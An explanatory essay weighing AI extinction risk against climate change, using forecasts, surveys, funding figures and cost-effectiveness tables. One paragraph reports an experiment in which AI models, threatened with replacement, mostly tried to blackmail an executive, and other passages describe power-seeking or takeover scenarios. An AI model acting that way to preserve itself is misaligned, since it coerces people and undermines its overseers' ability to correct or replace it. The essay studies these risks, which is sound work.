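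The tournament defined advanced AI by a long list of abilities. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected it in 2060, and the median expert in 2046. In April and May 2026 the institute polled another panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asking when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. Superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and experts expected this by 2030.

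The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that two of the group's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their timelines later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

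### From earlier arrival to extinction

An earlier date strengthens AISafety.info's premise about timing because it leaves less time for safety research. A calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the date's effect on the probability of disaster easier to see. He broke the risk of disaster by 2070 into steps. The first four were that companies can build powerful AI systems that plan (65%), that they have strong incentives to use them (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%), and that some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).

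65% × 80% × 40% × 65% = about 14%

Carlsmith then allowed for the chance that humanity would recover, and estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 5%. Someone who is now certain that such systems will arrive before 2070 can replace the first 65% with 100%, which raises the 5% to about 8% if nothing else changes. A rushed arrival could also make the later steps more likely, because developers would have less time to learn how to build safe systems, but that needs a separate argument. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

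Other estimates vary far more. Ben Garfinkel, whose estimate AISafety.info cites as a low one, puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4% and still thinks it justifies major efforts. Katja Grace puts the overall chance of "doom" at 19%, which includes some outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano sees a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain on the present course. These figures cover different events and periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

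Some of the spread may also come from how people handle small probabilities. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The institute then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and their median fell to 1 in 30 million. Karger later found that several people had chosen the lowest number on the list, so the second answer isn't obviously better than the first. Nobody has yet tested whether these comparisons change the answers of experts or superforecasters.

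### Who would survive?

Forecasters who doubted that a nuclear war or pandemic could end humanity pointed to people in remote places. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes without outside contact. Bombs would fall mainly on cities, and a virus cannot infect people it never reaches. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 80 engineered-pathogen catastrophes and between 1 in 5 and 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. These ratios are crude because each divides one median by another, but the difference between AI and the other two risks is large.

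AI seems more dangerous to survivors than nuclear war or a pandemic because it could keep looking for them or make the planet uninhabitable. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Sceptics replied that an AI would have no reason to hunt down isolated villagers who posed no threat, just as people have never bothered to exterminate raccoons. That is a fair answer to the worry that an AI would kill people deliberately, but an AI that changed the atmosphere for its own purposes would kill the villagers anyway.

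Specialists' estimates place engineered pathogens closest to AI as an extinction risk. They put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a third of the AI specialists' figure for AI. Ord also ranked engineered pandemics second to AI, at 1 in 30. A pathogen spreads by itself, and somebody could design one to be both more contagious and more deadly than natural diseases. Most teams expected technology to make this easier, and several forecasters thought that attack would be easier than defence. Others doubted that governments would want a weapon they could not target.

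The evidence for that second place is thin. Only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey. When the institute pooled experts from all fields, they ranked biological threats below both AI and nuclear war. The institute also kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared participants might come up with dangerous ideas. As a result, nobody had to defend these estimates in writing.

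### When AI is the cause of the other disasters

A ranking like this treats the hazards as separate, but many of the ways forecasters imagined AI killing people involved pathogens or nuclear weapons. If an AI designs and releases a virus, the deaths could count as either AI deaths or pandemic deaths. The arguments about survivors would then apply to AI as well, unless it had some way to kill the people the virus didn't.

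AISafety.info's case leaves out the danger that people could use AI to make a weapon. In a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. This makes AI in general more important, but the added risk comes from people misusing AI systems that obey them. Counting that risk under both misaligned AI and pandemics overstates both. The same problem arises when climate change helps to start a war.

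The overlap also matters for spending, because companies that screened their orders for synthetic DNA could stop a terrorist and might also stop a misaligned AI. The institute still asked the tournament's participants to divide resources between causes. When it asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 more researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. When it asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters' final answer gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. The institute suggests that they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear war overall, but was further short of the amount it deserved.

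## Critics who put other causes first

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". They gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those other risks but did not mention climate change.

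Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in a first survey agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, then asked 1,101 other American adults whether they agreed and why. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the results to match the population. Two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. Of these, 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet.

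Climate change came up often among the other priorities, though many people objected only to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. The 36% is about 123 people, or one in nine survey respondents. The view was more common among the younger half of the dissenters (43%) than the older half (28%). Some of the disagreement may also be about the word "alongside", which could mean that AI matters as much as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list.

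In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults, again through Prolific, to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. People answered in their own words, and this time the researchers weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change came first with 58%, ahead of nuclear and similar weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%). Only 9% named AI. When the pollster YouGov gave people a list in 2023, 38% picked climate change and 17% picked AI, so some people seem to find extinction by AI plausible only once somebody suggests it.

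These answers show which dangers come to mind, but they are poor evidence about the risks themselves. Someone who names climate change may still think extinction very unlikely. The answers do show that AISafety.info is replying to a common opinion, and several writers have defended versions of it at length.

### Harms that are already happening

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, answered the statement on the day it appeared. They argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war more likely, and catastrophic climate change, which they noted was missing from the statement, had very likely begun. Extinction by AI seemed to require an unpredictable scientific advance, while existing AI systems were already doing harm that people could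 start to reduce at once. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, also objects to ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones, because money and lawmakers' attention tend to follow the ranking.

One reply is AISafety.info's point that safety work has to be ready before dangerous AI arrives. The claim that dangerous AI is far off has also become harder to defend since 2023, as the forecasting tournament's misses on AI progress suggest. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint for climate researchers, warns that dangers from AI may arrive sooner than many effects of warming. Misaligned behaviour has already appeared in tests. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave sixteen AI models access to a fictional company's emails and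 threatened to replace them. Most of the models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. Blackmail is far less serious than extinction, but it is the kind of failure that worries AI safety researchers.

Lazar and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask why anyone should trust institutions to control future AI if they cannot control today's AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that the political and social damage from today's systems could make other existential risks worse. The paper proposes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are. If it is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and the two camps have less to disagree about.

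Most of these critics are comparing one AI problem with another, so their arguments don't help much in choosing between AI and climate change. But their point that present deaths count applies to climate change too. Warming already kills people, and any fair comparison has to include those deaths.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar argument in 2024, adding that technology companies and politicians use talk of extinction to draw attention away from their own failures. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this reasoning in steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives too much influence over policy, and turns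 public debate and legislation towards the future, so present harms go unaddressed.

They found the first link weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also point out that academics and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Still, the critics had offered little evidence of a causal link.

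Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply the argument directly to climate change. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for the others. Because superintelligence makes a better film villain than climate change, they expect people to worry too much about superintelligence and too little about climate change. But they do not try to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can show that films increase worry about AI but not that people now worry about it too much.

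The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by two political scientists at the University of Zurich (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different risks from AI.

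The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than extinction regardless of what they had read. There was some evidence of distraction in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

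Participants read only five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments cannot show what years of coverage do. They also measured distraction only from AI's own harms, not from climate change. As a further limitation, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that individuals may be able to worry about both things while governments and funders still shift their attention.

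The evidence on institutions is patchier. One analyst found that in the months after the burst of publicity in spring 2023, Google searches for AI ethics campaigners and organisations mostly held steady or rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November related to existential risk. The analyst worked in AI governance, closer to the people who worry about extinction, and a few months is a short time for foundations to change what they fund.

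News coverage of AI hasn't focused on extinction either. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a language model sorted the risks in a large collection of news about AI's negative effects, and existential risk made up about 3.5% of the total.

More than a year after the 2023 statement, people in the British survey still named climate change six times as often as AI. Spending on climate change has kept growing, but the growth rate fell from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2 to 3% in 2025, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group that tracks climate finance. The group suggests that maturing markets and cheaper technology may explain part of the slowdown, which overlaps with the AI boom. There is little sign that fear of AI has drawn attention or money away from climate change, although nobody has tested this properly.

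The dispute about distraction may also rest on a deeper one about how likely AI is to cause extinction. Any attention to a negligible risk is a waste, but few people would call a 10% risk of extinction a distraction.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Ord says his 10% for AI reflects more knowledge than he could fit into his chapters on the risks, and he does not derive it from a calculation. One critic of *The Precipice* objects that this makes the number impossible to scrutinise, and instead offers an estimate in four steps: AI that outperforms people at essentially everything arrives within a century (50%), it gains the power to take over (10%), it has a reason to do so (10%), and it then kills everyone or keeps control for good (10%).

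50% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%

This estimate is one two-hundredth of Ord's. The critic thinks intelligence alone does not bring power. Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time, and they rose by winning followers and taking over existing institutions, which might be difficult for an AI without a body. An AI also need not pursue any goal to the limit, since people often settle for what is good enough. An AI that did seize control might later change its aims.

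These doubts are reasonable, but the resulting estimate is no more reliable than Ord's. Changing each 10% to 30% raises the result 27-fold, to 1.35%, and it would be hard to prove that 30% is wrong. The critic acknowledges this and warns readers not to take the figures very seriously. Some of the reasoning has also become less convincing, especially the doubt that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could ever handle more than narrow tasks.

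Giving equal weight to estimates of 0.05% and 10% produces an average of about 5%. Sceptics can fairly reply that this method lets the highest guess largely determine the result. Agar and Vilaça remark that any group of friends could, in an hour, think up many horrible ways for humanity to die out, and that most of them would deserve little worry. But unlike most such scenarios, AI has been studied by specialists for years, and many of them remain worried. The wide range of estimates is a reason to distrust any single figure, including a very low one.

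Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, calls climate change the stronger known risk and AI a more uncertain risk that could prove larger. Chatonsky wants governments to act on both. A donor still has to choose between them, and the choice depends partly on how much money each problem already gets.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

The best recent figures for AI safety funding come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the field's main funders kept by the grant-making platform Manifund. Its entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another.

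| | AI safety | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $0.57 billion in 2025; $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | $6 to 10 billion in 2024 |
| All tracked finance | No comparable total | About $2.1 trillion in 2025 |
| People | 1,100 in a 2025 count; perhaps a few thousand | 3,000 to 4,000 at the Nature Conservancy alone |

The climate philanthropy figure and the staff numbers come from 80,000 Hours. The organisation thinks the count of 1,100 is too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The Nature Conservancy is a conservation charity, so not all of its staff work on climate change, but it is one of many organisations in the field.

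Comparing the $2.1 trillion with AI philanthropy is misleading. Much of the $2.1 trillion is commercial investment, and in 2024 it included $332 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps. The AI figure leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Comparing philanthropy for both causes is fairer. By that measure, climate change gets about four times as much as AI safety, compared with more than a thousand times as much when the $2.1 trillion is used.

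That gap is also closing. AI safety philanthropy is on course to more than triple in a year, and over half of the 2026 total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. In July 2026 it announced a single grant of $160 million, more than a quarter of what all the listed funders gave in 2025. People were already saying in 2023 that AI safety was no longer neglected. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, a discussion from that year, one contributor replied that a problem the world takes seriously should be measured against the global effort to move away from fossil fuels. AI safety is still neglected by that standard, but a field can be much smaller than the energy transition and still have more money than it can use well.

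*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how that could happen. In its main scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic become able to sell their shares. The field could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of it that year, and would not catch up until 2033. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it uses a narrow definition of AI safety, which puts 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, well under half of the total on Manifund's list. Still, a shortage of people and good projects would lower the value of an extra dollar. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) already urges effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to more neglected questions, such as the character and welfare of AI systems.

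### When the ranking flips

These figures let us compare the two causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose that both problems are equally tractable, and that climate philanthropy is $8 billion a year and AI safety philanthropy is $1.85 billion. An extra $1 million then raises AI safety funding by 0.054% and climate funding by 0.0125%, so AI safety scores 4.3 times higher on neglectedness.

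For scale, take 0.4% (the superforecasters) and 10% (Ord) as low and high estimates for AI, and 0.01% (Hilton) and 0.1% (Ord) for climate change. If only existential risk counts, as it nearly does for a longtermist, the low AI figure and the high climate figure give:

(0.4% ÷ 0.1%) × 4.3 = about 17

An extra dollar would then do 17 times as much good on AI.

Another way to compare the two risks is to count only expected deaths this century. The World Health Organization estimates that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. Over 75 years, that rate would come to about 19 million deaths. A 0.1% chance that climate change kills all 8 billion people adds 8 million expected deaths, for a total of 27 million. A 0.4% chance of extinction from AI amounts to 32 million expected deaths.

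(32 million ÷ 27 million) × 4.3 = about 5

| AI risk | Climate risk | AI's advantage per dollar, existential risk only | AI's advantage per dollar, deaths this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 17 | 5 |
| 0.4% | 0.01% | 170 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 430 | 130 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 4,300 | 180 |

The 10% rows overstate the deaths somewhat, because Ord's figure includes disasters that leave people alive.

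AI ranks ahead of climate change in every row, with or without longtermism. At the low estimate, though, the two problems are almost the same size if only this century's deaths count (32 million against 27 million), and AI leads mainly because it receives less funding. Longtermism multiplies AI's advantage by about 3 if the climate risk is 0.1% and by about 24 if it is 0.01%.

Several plausible changes would put climate change first. With the critic's 0.05% for AI, expected deaths from AI fall to 4 million, and a dollar spent on climate change does about one and a half times as much good this century as a dollar spent on AI safety. A longtermist would still favour AI by about two to one, unless AI safety funding also reached the $6.84 billion in Chuzeville's scenario. The World Health Organization's estimate covers only a few causes of death and leaves out others, such as war. If the true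 death toll from climate change were more than about seven times as high, climate change would lead in the first row of the last column.

The assumption of equal tractability matters just as much. Engineers know how to replace a coal plant, but nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence. Someone who counts this century's deaths, using the low estimate for AI and the high one for climate change, should give to climate change if a 1% increase in funding would remove more than five times as large a share of the climate problem as of the AI problem. A longtermist using the same estimates should do so only if the share were more than 17 times as large.
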